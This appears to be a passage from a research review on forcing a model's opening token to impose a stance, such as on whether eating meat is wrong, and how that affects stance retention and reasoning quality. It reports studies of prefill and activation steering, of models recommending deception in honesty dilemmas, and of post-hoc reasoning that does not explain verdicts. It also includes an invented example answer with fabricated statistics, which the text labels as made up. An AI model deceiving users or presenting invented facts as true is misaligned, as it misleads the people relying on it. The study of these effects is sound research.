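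Judges should read each answer in full, without knowing which condition produced it, and score its stance as target, opposite, neutral or refusal. They should be told to check whether the answer concludes that eating meat is wrong, not whether it says yes, so that the same rule works for both wordings of the question. An answer that reverts after the forced first token does not count as adherence.

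String matching is too crude to identify reliably which option an answer chose. In the study by Wang and colleagues, it was correct only 55 percent of the time. A Mistral model given four examples was correct 72 percent of the time, and the same model was correct 96 percent of the time after training on 80 hand-labelled answers. An experimenter who uses a language model as judge should therefore label a sample by hand and report how often the judge agrees. Using two judges from companies other than the tested model's maker would be better still. Huang used a Claude model to read the free choices, including those of other Claude models, and notes that this risks circularity.

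The reasoning should be scored separately, by a judge who cannot see the answer's opening. A judge who has seen "Yes" may read the reasons as support for it, and the word may reveal the condition. Deleting the first sentence from every answer in all five conditions removes most of this information and treats the conditions alike. The judge first writes down which conclusion the remaining text supports, then scores the reasoning on three criteria.

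| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | A central claim is false | A minor claim is false or impossible to check | No false claims found |
| Support for the conclusion | The reasons support another conclusion, or none | They support it only with a large gap | They support it |
| Treatment of objections | Mentions none | Mentions one without answering it | States a serious objection fairly and answers it |

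Comparing the judge's conclusion with the stance scored on the whole text reveals answers whose argument contradicts their verdict. If an answer opens with "Yes" and then spends two paragraphs explaining why meat is a normal part of a healthy diet, its reasons don't support its opening. A high score still doesn't show that the reasons produced the verdict, since good reasons can also be constructed afterward to justify it.

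*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed scheme to score answers to 10,000 everyday value dilemmas in Chinese. Two judge models match each free answer to one or more of four possible actions. For each action, human annotators listed about 13 points that good reasoning might cover, grouped under consequences, justification, risks, responsibility and feasibility. The score is the percentage of these points that the answer covers. Such lists make judges more consistent, but factual accuracy needs a separate score because an answer can still earn credit for a listed point that it supports with an invented statistic.

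Even a perfect measure of stance would cover only the answers it was applied to. Shen and colleagues compared models' answers to value questions with their ratings of concrete actions, such as taking in elderly parents or finding them a care home, and in most cases found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3. A model that maintains for two paragraphs that eating meat is wrong may still recommend a steakhouse when asked for dinner ideas. Detecting that inconsistency would take follow-up questions about actions.

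### How certain a difference is

Suppose that 60 percent of answers hold the target stance when the experimenter forces it, against 25 percent in the baseline, with 200 independent answers in each condition. The difference is 0.35, and its 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.09

The true difference therefore plausibly lies between 0.26 and 0.44, well clear of zero.

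This margin depends heavily on the answers being independent. In Huang's yes-no trials, repeated answers to the same prompt were unanimous in 82 to 92 percent of cases for the better-behaved models, while logically equivalent prompts could produce opposite majorities. If 200 answers consist of ten repeats for each of 20 questions and the repeats always agree, they contain only as much information as 20 answers. The margin then grows to about 0.29, and the same difference of 0.35 is barely distinguishable from zero. Many questions answered once therefore give more information than a few questions answered many times. Using the same questions in every condition also helps, because the experimenter can then treat each question's two wordings as a pair and calculate the difference between them.

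Adherence should also be reported separately for each of the two wordings. An average adherence of 0.60 could combine 0.75 when the forced token is "Yes" with 0.45 when it is "No". Half the difference, 0.15, measures how much adherence depends on the wording and its forced token.

Errors by the judge usually make an effect look smaller. If the judge misclassifies 5 percent of answers in each direction, true adherence rates of 0.60 and 0.25 would be measured as 0.59 and 0.275, reducing the difference from 0.35 to 0.315. If the neutral token raises adherence only from 0.25 to 0.30, a test with 200 answers per condition could easily miss the change, because the margin of error on the difference is about 0.09. Cutting that margin to 0.05 would take about 610 independent answers per condition.

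## Whether the finished answer keeps the imposed stance

The main evidence on whether an answer keeps an imposed position comes from a preference experiment in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (June 2026). The experiment gave eight models text that favoured one of two options, such as indie or blockbuster games, and checked which option each model chose in its finished answer. The imposed text was much longer than one token, and the questions were about tastes.

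### An experiment on settled preferences

GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions about everyday choices such as food, travel and household habits, under instructions to avoid politics and moral dilemmas. Removing duplicates left 1,527. The researchers asked each model every question in seven wordings that required a choice, and kept a question for that model only if it chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions. Without intervention, the model almost never chooses the other option on these questions.

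The tested model then wrote text in favour of each option. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to guess from the text alone which option it supported, and the researchers dropped any text that failed this check. They placed the rest in one of three positions:

- **In the reasoning.** The text was the start of a reasoning trace that leaned towards an option and broke off mid-sentence. Some closed models do not accept text in their real reasoning, so they received it in a visible block marked as thinking.
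- **At the start of the answer.** About 25 words committed to an option and broke off mid-sentence.
- **In an earlier answer.** The model's previous turn contained a complete answer, and the user then asked for one final choice.

GPT-5 judged the final position of each answer. An answer counted as moving away from the text if it ended on the other option or hedged. This is broader than reversion, which requires the answer to end at the model's usual position.

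### How often the imposed choice held

When the inserted text opposed Claude Opus 4.5's preference, the model moved away from that text in 48.6 percent of cases if it was in the reasoning, but far less often if it was at the start of the answer. After each answer, the researchers also asked the model whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier text.

| Position of the opposing text | Moved away from the imposed choice | Attributed text to someone else | Kept the choice but attributed text to someone else |
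|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 49% | 34% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | about 19% | 35% | 28% |
| Earlier answer | about 33% | 9% | 4% |

The two approximate figures are sums of the experiment's separate rates for answers in which Opus did and did not identify the text as foreign. A later analysis of how Opus changed course covers only 74 answers with an opposing opening, which would be 11 percent. On either figure, about 25 words moved Opus from almost never choosing an option to choosing it in at least 80 percent of answers.

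An imposed stance may not last through a conversation. In 28 percent of cases (last column), Opus continued an opposing opening to the end and then, when asked, said that some of the text was not its own.

These figures do not establish that the start of the answer is the best position for a constraint, because the texts differed as well as their positions. The reasoning text was written under instructions to hedge and not reach a conclusion, while the opening of an answer had to state its position outright. The earlier answer was as committed as that opening, but the request for a final choice may have prompted Opus to reconsider. When the text was in the reasoning or an earlier answer, Opus also still had to write the verdict itself.

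Gemini 3 Flash moved away from opposing reasoning in 30.1 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly moved away from opposing text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 mostly followed it. Each model had its own set of questions, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

The researchers also tested text that agreed with the model's preference, which shows how often answers depart from the imposed stance for reasons other than a conflict with that preference. In all eight models, the odds of departing were much higher when the text opposed the preference.

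| Model | Questions with a stable preference | Odds ratio, opposing against agreeing text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 652 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 667 | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 578 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 673 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 458 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-coder | 633 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 346 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 494 | 6.5 |

An odds ratio compares two rates but doesn't show how high either one is. Gemma usually kept the imposed choice, but it has the second-highest ratio because it hardly ever abandoned a choice it already preferred. Opus moved away from opposing text about a third of the time, averaged over the three positions. Its ratio of 32.4 implies that it moved away from agreeing text only 1 or 2 percent of the time, so nearly all of its moves were responses to the imposed position.

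### How answers change course

About 70 percent of the answers in which Opus abandoned an opposing opening signalled the change with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", and about a quarter switched to the other option without acknowledging it. In one case, the opening called colour-coded folders superior to text labels and stopped mid-sentence. Opus finished the sentence in two words, then wrote that it would lean towards text labels because they are unambiguous and work for colourblind people.

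The model can also abandon the imposed stance much later in the answer. After an opening that praised a weekend in the city, Opus wrote a paragraph about jazz clubs and cafés, then two about the countryside, and finally chose the countryside. A judge who read only the first two paragraphs would have counted this answer as keeping the stance.

Imposing text in the reasoning can also fail because the model's final answer may not follow that reasoning. In one case, the imposed text favoured knitting a scarf over folding origami. Opus completed the thought in favour of knitting, ended its reasoning, and then answered that it would choose origami.

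In a follow-up, the researchers included questions on which Opus had been less consistent and grouped them by how many of the seven runs agreed. The more consistent the preference, the more often Opus moved away from opposing text, and the difference was considerable. If a model has no settled default on a disputed moral question, an imposed stance might therefore hold more often than the main results suggest.

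The style of the text mattered less. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the Claude models became much more likely to identify it as foreign, but across the eight models, rephrasing barely changed how often answers moved away from it. A system prompt warning Opus that someone might have inserted text into its turns had a larger effect, raising its rate of moving away from opposing text by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the position.

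### From tastes to moral questions

Opus may have abandoned some openings for a reason that would not apply to moral questions. After an opening that recommended satin sheets and described how they feel on the skin, Opus broke off to point out that it has no tactile experiences, then leaned towards cotton. "Eating meat is wrong" doesn't imply that the model has senses, so it would not provoke this objection.

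Another version used 331 questions about ethics and the model's own conduct, such as whether it would endorse a statement about seeking power. With opposing text in the reasoning, Opus moved away in 86.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 66.3 percent. Both rates are far higher than those for questions about tastes.

This is only limited evidence against imposing values, because the questions were not contested in the way that eating meat is. One was whether it is acceptable to wake a niece for school. The imposed first answer was that this is wrong because it would disrupt her sleep. Opus then answered that it was acceptable and described its first response as overthinking. Few people would dispute the second answer, so Opus was correcting a mistake more than defending one side of a disagreement. The published rates also combine the ethics questions with questions about power-seeking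 and deception, which safety training targets directly.

The question of whether eating meat is wrong probably falls between the folder example and the niece example. It matters more to people than how to label a folder, but a model has less reason to treat either answer as a plain error than it does in the niece example.

### Why a model might hold or revert

One explanation for reversion is that what the model will write is already determined before its first token. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared models before and after alignment training (which they call post-training). They sampled 50 answers to each of eight open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The post-trained model's answers concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model's in every case.

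They then imposed a different topic with a few words, such as "Haggis is", and measured the entropy of the tokens that followed. Entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads out. In the post-trained model, entropy was higher when "Haggis is" followed the open-ended prompt than when it followed a request to describe haggis. This held for all eight prompts, and the base model showed the reverse.

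Another of their tests did force a single token. The researchers took 20 prompts, appended one token at the point where the answer of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct begins, and measured how the entropy changed from H to H′. They tried tokens from very likely to unlikely and found a roughly linear relationship:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Here S = −ln p(v) is the surprise of the forced token, and a and β are fitted constants. In the chat setting β was strongly negative, so entropy fell after a token of ordinary surprise, but more surprising tokens raised it. A "Yes" with a probability of 0.20 has a surprise of 1.6, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Forcing the rarer "Yes" should therefore leave the model less certain about its second token.

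Higher entropy gives more probability to less favoured tokens, and some of those may lead back to the model's own position. This does not show that answers reverted, and Asvin G. and Lindsey did not count how many did. A topic is also easier to change than a stance, because a model that was about to discuss pizza can discuss haggis without contradicting anything it would otherwise have written.

According to the other account, the model makes a choice at the end of the prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which one it completed, and calculated from these choices how strongly it favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict that score at the token that ends the user's message, before the model had written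 anything. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured preferences at about 0.87.

A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They report that the closing token has an important causal role in the choice between two tasks. This suggests an intervention there might flip a choice, but the evidence is tentative. Their clearest result came from intervening on the task descriptions instead. They added the preference direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. As they varied the sign and strength of this intervention, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

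On both accounts, a forced "Yes" adds a statement that conflicts with the model's existing preference but does not erase that preference, so later tokens can draw on both. That would fit the finding that Opus moved away from the forced opening more often when its preference was more consistent. It does not explain why most answers kept an opening that opposed the model's preference. The words already written must also influence what follows, and a recent experiment measured how much influence a single word can have.

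### What one forced word does to the next answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, forced exactly one token, a "Yes" or "No", as a model's whole answer to a question, then asked another question about the same thing. The questions covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Some were matters of classification, such as whether chess is a sport, and others were evaluative, such as whether most politicians are honest. Across 3,600 ordered pairs of questions and 22 open models, the measure of influence was

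κ = ℓ(second question | first answer "Yes") − ℓ(second question | first answer "No")

where ℓ is the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" in the second answer. A positive κ means that the first answer pulls the second in the same direction.

In 21 of the models, changing the first answer shifted the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of between 6 and 22 percentage points. The exception was the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at 71 points. But a forced "Yes" did not consistently lead to more agreement. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive κ. Some of this may be ordinary consistency, since calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Yet in one Qwen model, the share of positive pairs rose from 12 to 81 percent when the system prompt described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

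Armstrong also found a direction in each model's activations that separated a forced "Yes" from a forced "No" across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17 percent of the forced word's effect on the second answer. One forced token can therefore change a model's activations in a way that affects later text, though not always toward the stance the token suggests. The experiment measured only the next one-word answer, so it does not show whether a two-paragraph answer would keep supporting the first "Yes".

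### The missing test, and what longer openings can show

A brief search of preprints in November 2026 found no experiment that forces exactly one token towards a value stance and then scores both the stance and the reasoning of the whole answer. Such an experiment may exist, but the closest studies found each leave out part of this test. For example, *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, uses "token-forcing" to mean reading the probabilities of the option letters A and B straight after the dilemma, which imposes no stance and produces no argument to score.

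The 25-word openings show that a model can write a complete answer in favour of something it would not have chosen. Even an explicit commitment does not guarantee this, since Opus abandoned some openings that had already stated a choice and begun to defend it. These results do not measure how often an answer would keep the imposed stance after a single forced token. The opening about satin sheets begins with "I" and the one about the city begins with "A", and neither token alone would favour any option.

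Even a first token that signals a side will probably keep the finished answer on that side less often than a committed opening of 25 words, which can rule out continuations such as "Yes, but". How much less often is unknown, but an experimenter could measure it by cutting the same opening to ten tokens, then three, then one, and scoring the finished answers each time.

The results for the longer openings also do not show how good the reasoning was, because the judge in the preference experiment recorded only the final choice.

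## How taking a stance first changes the argument for it

### Reasons that come after the verdict

Let x be the prompt, v the verdict, and r the reasons for it. A model that reasons first draws r from p(r | x) and then v from p(v | x, r), so the reasons can change the verdict. A model that answers first draws v from p(v | x) as its first token and then draws r from p(r | x, v). Constraining the first token replaces p(v | x) with q(v) but does not change p(r | x, v).

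When someone chooses the model's first word in advance, the reasons the model then writes can't have influenced that word, but the word does influence the reasons. In human writing, arguments against eating meat usually follow a statement that it is wrong, so a model trained on such writing is more likely to make those arguments after a "Yes" to the question "Is eating meat wrong?" To take invented figures, a model that reasons first might lead with animal suffering half the time, but 85 percent of the time after a forced "Yes" and 15 percent after a forced "No". Someone who reads the "Yes" answer may conclude that concern about suffering led to the verdict, but the reasoning is post hoc, because the verdict came first and led the model to talk about suffering.

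The order would matter less if models were consistent. The probability of a pair of reasons and verdict can be factored either way:

p(r | x) · p(v | x, r) = p(v | x) · p(r | x, v)

A model's outputs need not satisfy this equation, because its two sides describe texts written in different orders and nothing in how a model generates text makes them equal. If the outputs did satisfy it, the model would give the same mix of reasons after "Yes" as it gives before "Yes" when it reasons first.

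A rival view is that the order matters little because the model settles its answer while processing the question, before it writes anything. Its reasons would then be post-hoc in ordinary answers too, and a forced "Yes" would only replace one early commitment with another. Even then, the considerations a model mentions after an unprompted "Yes" may have influenced its choice of that word, whereas they can't have influenced a forced "Yes".

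### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested how soon models settle on an answer. They used four kinds of yes-no question and five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote its reasoning and chose option A or B. The order of the options was random, so a preference for one letter could not be mistaken for an early answer.

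For 500 training questions in each task, the researchers recorded the model's activations at that final colon and grouped them by the answer the model went on to give. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the activations:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A test on 500 new questions measured how closely the activations at the colon pointed along w. The measure of success was AUC, the probability that the activations in a random "yes" case point more closely along w than those in a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

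| Question | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 |

On social norms, the task closest to a value question, the answer was almost fully readable before the models had written any reasoning. Most of these questions were easy, such as whether keeping things clean is appropriate, so the signal may be weaker on disputed questions. Answers were least readable on the logic task, where reasoning helped accuracy most, as one would expect if the models worked out those answers while writing.

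An answer that can be read early can still change. The researchers took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or an edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. On social norms, the ellipsis changed at most 2 percent of answers, while the misleading reasoning changed 10 to 38 percent. On anachronisms, the misleading reasoning changed 52 to 78 percent. The models rarely needed the reasoning to reach their answer, but contrary reasoning could often change it. A forced "Yes" differs from misleading reasoning because it contradicts the early answer without giving a reason.

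### Changing the answer and reading the reasons

Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt. Pushing towards the opposite answer flipped more than half of the models' correct answers. Equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to w flipped fewer, and their effect levelled off at around 50 percent, the error rate of random guessing.

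GPT-5-mini then judged the reasoning in the flipped answers, checking whether it contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had it classify a random sample of 200 answers twice. The first pass gave these counts:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

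False premises appeared in 155 of the 200 answers (77.5 percent), and in 148 (74 percent) the conclusion did not follow. The judge probably erred on the five answers it labeled sound, because every answer in the sample was wrong. On the second pass, the judge gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time.

One answer had a false premise. A Qwen model that had been steered towards approving of "telling on people" equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. In another answer, the conclusion did not follow. A Gemma model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

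These rates do not estimate the effect of forcing a "Yes", because the sample mixes models, tasks and steering strengths, and answers with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger. The steering also continued through the tokens that state the final answer, so it may sometimes have changed the answer directly while the reasoning was unaffected. That would explain the limes example. "False premise" is also a looser label on moral questions. Equating telling on people with whistleblowing, for example, is arguably more a flattering description than a false statement.

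The researchers tested only one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Steering it along w had barely more effect than random pushes, and the AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason settle more of their answers while reasoning. If so, the rival view would apply mainly to models that answer without a trained reasoning stage.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a case where thinking rarely helped. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo ran Qwen3-8B 210 times, with five system prompts and with thinking switched on or off. It recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking on. In one trace the model considered whether the car might already be near the car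 wash, dropped the point, and recommended walking.

Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's internal state just before it gave its verdict. The second model's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 selected runs (68 percent), compared with 17 percent of readings on unrelated prompts. This included five of the six runs that ended in "drive". The sample is small and covers a single question, and Jo calls this part preliminary.

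So the rival view is at least partly right for ordinary models on easy questions. But a forced token does not fully replace the model's earlier commitment, because it leaves the activations from the question unchanged. If those activations favour "No", the reasons the model gives after a forced "Yes" might contradict that answer more often than if the model had chosen "Yes" itself, but neither study measured this.

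### Deciding before or after reasoning in moral dilemmas

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. The researchers compared two prompts, one telling the models to reason and then decide, and the other telling them to decide and then give their reasons.

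A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution to society), and eight were deontological (about duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable). The gap in the table is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share. The last column runs from 0 (the model always saves the smaller group when the sizes differ) to 1 (it always saves the larger).

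| Order | Gap, all dilemmas | Gap, age dilemmas | Gap, gender dilemmas | Saves the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then decide | 0.052 | 0.364 | −0.143 | 0.792 |
| Decide, then reason | 0.230 | 0.576 | −0.003 | 0.641 |

The two rows differ, so the models were not consistent in the sense of the equation above. When they decided first, they gave more consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group less often. This is possible because the consequentialist list includes reasons such as future contribution, which can defend saving one doctor over five criminals. Samway and colleagues suspect that immediate decisions rely on associations with traits such as age or status, and that the models then construct reasons to fit. They also found that how often models saved the larger group correlated more closely with the reasons given before deciding than with those given afterwards.

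Part of the shift could simply be because the two orders led to different decisions, which need different defences. Comparing the reasons only where both orders led to the same decision would separate this effect from that of the order itself.

Reasoning first does not always lead models to favour duties over outcomes, either. Of six models trained to reason, five gave more consequentialist reasons than similar ordinary models prompted to reason first, by up to 0.34 on the gap.

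In this experiment, the prompt set whether the verdict or the reasons came first, and the models chose their own verdicts. With a forced token, someone else chooses the verdict, so the difference in how often models save the larger group does not apply here. The change in the kind of reasons might still apply, since a model with a forced token also writes its reasons after the verdict.

### Choosing at once or after 64 sentences

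*Think Before You Lie* varies how much a model writes before it chooses. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user can either accept the praise or correct the mistake and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models had to choose either immediately or after deliberating for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or for an unspecified length. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash and open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families.

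When the models chose immediately, the honest option was more probable about 80 percent of the time. Deliberation made honesty more likely across the model families, and longer deliberation generally increased it further. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, although the amount of reasoning made little difference. An immediate verdict can therefore differ systematically from a considered one, and forcing the verdict at the start prevents deliberation from changing it.

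The researchers then tested whether the written reasons explained the choices. They took reasoning traces from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, half ending in honest recommendations and half in deceptive ones, and cut each trace off before it revealed the choice. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the choice from the remaining text, which averaged almost 1,000 words. It was right about 97 percent of the time for honest endings and about 53 percent for deceptive ones.

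The traces are more informative than the researchers' comparison of the second figure to chance suggests. A rater guessing at random would also have mislabelled half of the honest recommendations, whereas Gemini called only 3 percent of them deceptive. When Gemini predicted deception, it was right about 95 percent of the time (0.53 / 0.56). Still, nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that looked like the lead-up to an honest one, so in those cases the reasoning did not account for the recommendation even though it came first.

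The researchers explain this partly by how stable each answer is. When they read the model's choice after every sentence of its reasoning, it stayed with honesty for longer stretches than with deception. Rewording the question, sampling again and adding noise to the activations also overturned deceptive choices more often than honest ones. Asking a model to reason could move it towards honesty even before it had written any reasoning. On this account, deliberation works more by giving the model extra chances to settle into its stable default than by finding better arguments. A long argument after a forced stance might drift towards the default in the same way, though the study did not test that.

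### Early commitment and the values a model prefers

Forcing a verdict on a balanced question makes the model commit early when the better answer may be not to commit at all. In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recognise such cases. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas from fields such as medicine and business, and for each one wrote 11 descriptions of a character with particular values. The model had to say whether the character would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". Because the description specifies the character's values, these questions have correct answers.

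When the character ranked one value above the other, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right about 95 percent of the time. When the character held both values equally, so that "ambiguous" was correct, GPT-5 was right 24 percent of the time and Claude 51 percent. In one failure, Qwen3-32B alternated between a customer's consent and an employee's job, with a "maybe" for each, and then answered "No".

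Lee and colleagues found that failed reasoning more often showed early commitment (favouring one side too soon) and overcommitment (then sticking to it). This is partly true by definition, because they describe both patterns as commitments to incorrect judgments. When the correct answer is "ambiguous", taking either side early is already a mistake. The result therefore does not show that early commitment causes bad reasoning, or that a forced "Yes" would harm an argument on a question where either side is defensible.

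They also measured how easily a model moves towards one value when it conflicts with another. In an invented example, 0 means always choosing safety, 1 means always choosing self-esteem, and a model's default is 0.6. If a description of someone who puts safety first moves the model to 0.2, it has moved 0.4 out of a possible 0.6, so its steerability towards safety is 0.67. Across models and pairs of values, steerability towards one value tended to be lower when the default preference for the other was stronger, with a correlation of −0.243.

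This relationship was weak and varied by model family. The correlation was −0.629 for the Qwen models and −0.547 for Llama, but not statistically significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. The researchers steered with descriptions in the prompt, so the result is only suggestive for forced tokens. It fits the finding that Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned an imposed opening more often when its own preference was more consistent.

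### Coherent arguments for opposite stances

Lu and colleagues showed that a model can argue well for a position it would not have chosen. They used the internal direction that separates support from opposition, which they call the valence-assent axis because it tracks both what the model rates as good and what it accepts as true. Their method steers activations rather than forcing tokens, so it can directly influence every sentence of the argument.

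A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was asked to evaluate 30 statements critically and end each answer with a one-sentence conclusion. The statements covered disputed social issues, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, including the claim that aliens have visited Earth. Steering along the axis moved the answers from opposition to support. The reasoning shifted too, but less than the conclusions did (regression slopes of 0.47 and 0.79).

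The researchers counted reasoning as sound if it was factually correct and consistent with the conclusion. The model reasoned soundly in 66.7 percent of answers when pushed hardest towards opposition, but in only 36.7 percent when pushed hardest towards support. The choice of statements probably explains some of this difference, because it is easier to argue soundly against alien visits than for them. The gap might be smaller on a question such as eating meat, where both sides have serious arguments.

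Some of the bad arguments relied on falsehoods. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". In other cases, steering changed which facts the model used. On a question about toads and frogs, it described their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". One-sided arguments like these are harder to catch than false ones because every sentence can be true. In the dictionary task, steering changed the answers whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after the answer.

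An argument can be coherent, in that its reasons support its conclusion, and still be poor. Both of these invented answers to "Is eating meat wrong?" begin with "Yes" and keep to it:

> **Answer A.** Yes. Farmed animals can suffer, and most people in rich countries can eat well without meat. Enjoying the taste is not a good enough reason to cause that suffering. Someone with no other adequate food has a much stronger excuse.

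> **Answer B.** Yes. Eating meat shortens life by eleven years, and no traditional society ate it regularly. Anything so harmful and unnatural is wrong, so eating meat is wrong.

Answer B is, if anything, more tightly argued than A. Its conclusion follows directly from its general rule, while A relies on the reader accepting that taste does not outweigh suffering. But B's statistic and history are made up, and it addresses no objections. A judge who scored only stance and coherence would rate B at least as highly as A.

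### Arguing an assigned side

A defender of forced stances can reply that people often argue for positions they were assigned. Debating students argue the side their coach gives them, and defence lawyers represent clients they may not believe are innocent. Their reasons are post-hoc in the sense used here, but people generally accept this because they know that someone else chose the position. Whether an argument is good also doesn't depend on why someone made it. If suffering is a strong reason not to eat meat, it is still a strong reason when a model mentions it only because of a forced "Yes".

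The reply is a good one if the operator discloses that it chose the side. A reader who knows this can treat the answer as the case for one position and look elsewhere for the other. Without disclosure, the reader may think the model weighed both sides and give its verdict some weight as evidence. The text doesn't show that a token was forced, so the operator has to say so. Labeling it "AI-generated" would not be enough, because the reader still wouldn't know that the conclusion was chosen before the argument was written.

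Disclosure does not prevent the model from inventing facts. A lawyer may choose which evidence to stress but may not make it up, and the same standard would allow Answer A and rule out Answer B. An operator who forces a stance therefore also has to check the claims the model makes in its defence. This check should be most careful where the model has been pushed furthest from its default, because Lu and colleagues found that sound reasoning declined there.

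## Effects on the accuracy and length of reasoning

Researchers have used mathematics problems and factual questions, which have known correct answers, to measure how an opening changes the reasoning that follows. It is hard to tell whether a forced opening has made the reasoning behind a moral verdict worse, because there is no answer key to check the verdict against.

### Openings that lengthen or shorten the reasoning

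Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three small models trained on the reasoning of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these models began at least 92 percent of their reasoning traces with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". The researchers forced the traces to begin with each of these words in turn and let the model write the rest.

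The table compares the two longer openings with the two shorter ones on GSM8K and the harder competition problems of MATH-500. The lengths are average token counts, including the first 50 tokens.

| Model and problems | Length after "To" or "First" | Length after "Okay" or "Alright" | Correct after "To" or "First" | Correct after "Okay" or "Alright" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 168 | 1,659 | 82.8% | 88.5% |
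| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 170 | 1,189 | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 158 | 1,554 | 71.3% | 88.5% |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 404 | 3,553 | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 383 | 3,010 | 75.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 387 | 3,303 | 58.6% | 81.7% |

Traces that opened with "Okay" or "Alright" were seven to ten times as long, and the true gap is probably larger because the researchers stopped measuring at 8,192 tokens. These traces also reached the correct answer more often, by 3 points for Qwen-7B on GSM8K and by 23 points for Llama-8B on MATH-500.

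On easy problems, much of the extra text is checking. In one problem, Qwen-7B took 125 tokens to find the age of a boy's sister, 28, when its response began with "First". It took 1,030 tokens to reach the same answer when its response began with "Okay", because it kept verifying the result and trying other methods.

The effect was weaker on programming tasks, where Qwen-7B wrote 1,622 tokens after "First" and 2,797 after "Okay". On logic puzzles, it wrote 283 tokens after "First" and 926 after "Okay".

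### How one word keeps its influence

The first word of a reasoning trace might affect the trace's length only by influencing the words right after it. For example, "Okay" might lead to "so I need to figure out", which might lead to a long trace. To test this, Liu and colleagues took existing traces, replaced only the first word, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue.

The first word still affected the length of the reasoning. When "To" replaced "Okay" or "Alright" on GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B wrote an average of 419 tokens after it instead of 1,461, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 86.3 percent. The reverse replacement lengthened the rest of the trace in all three models, though by as little as 19 tokens in Qwen-7B.

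To find where the first word makes a difference, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities under two first words, with all the other text identical. At each position t they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ:

Jₜ = ½ · KL(pₜ ‖ mₜ) + ½ · KL(p′ₜ ‖ mₜ)

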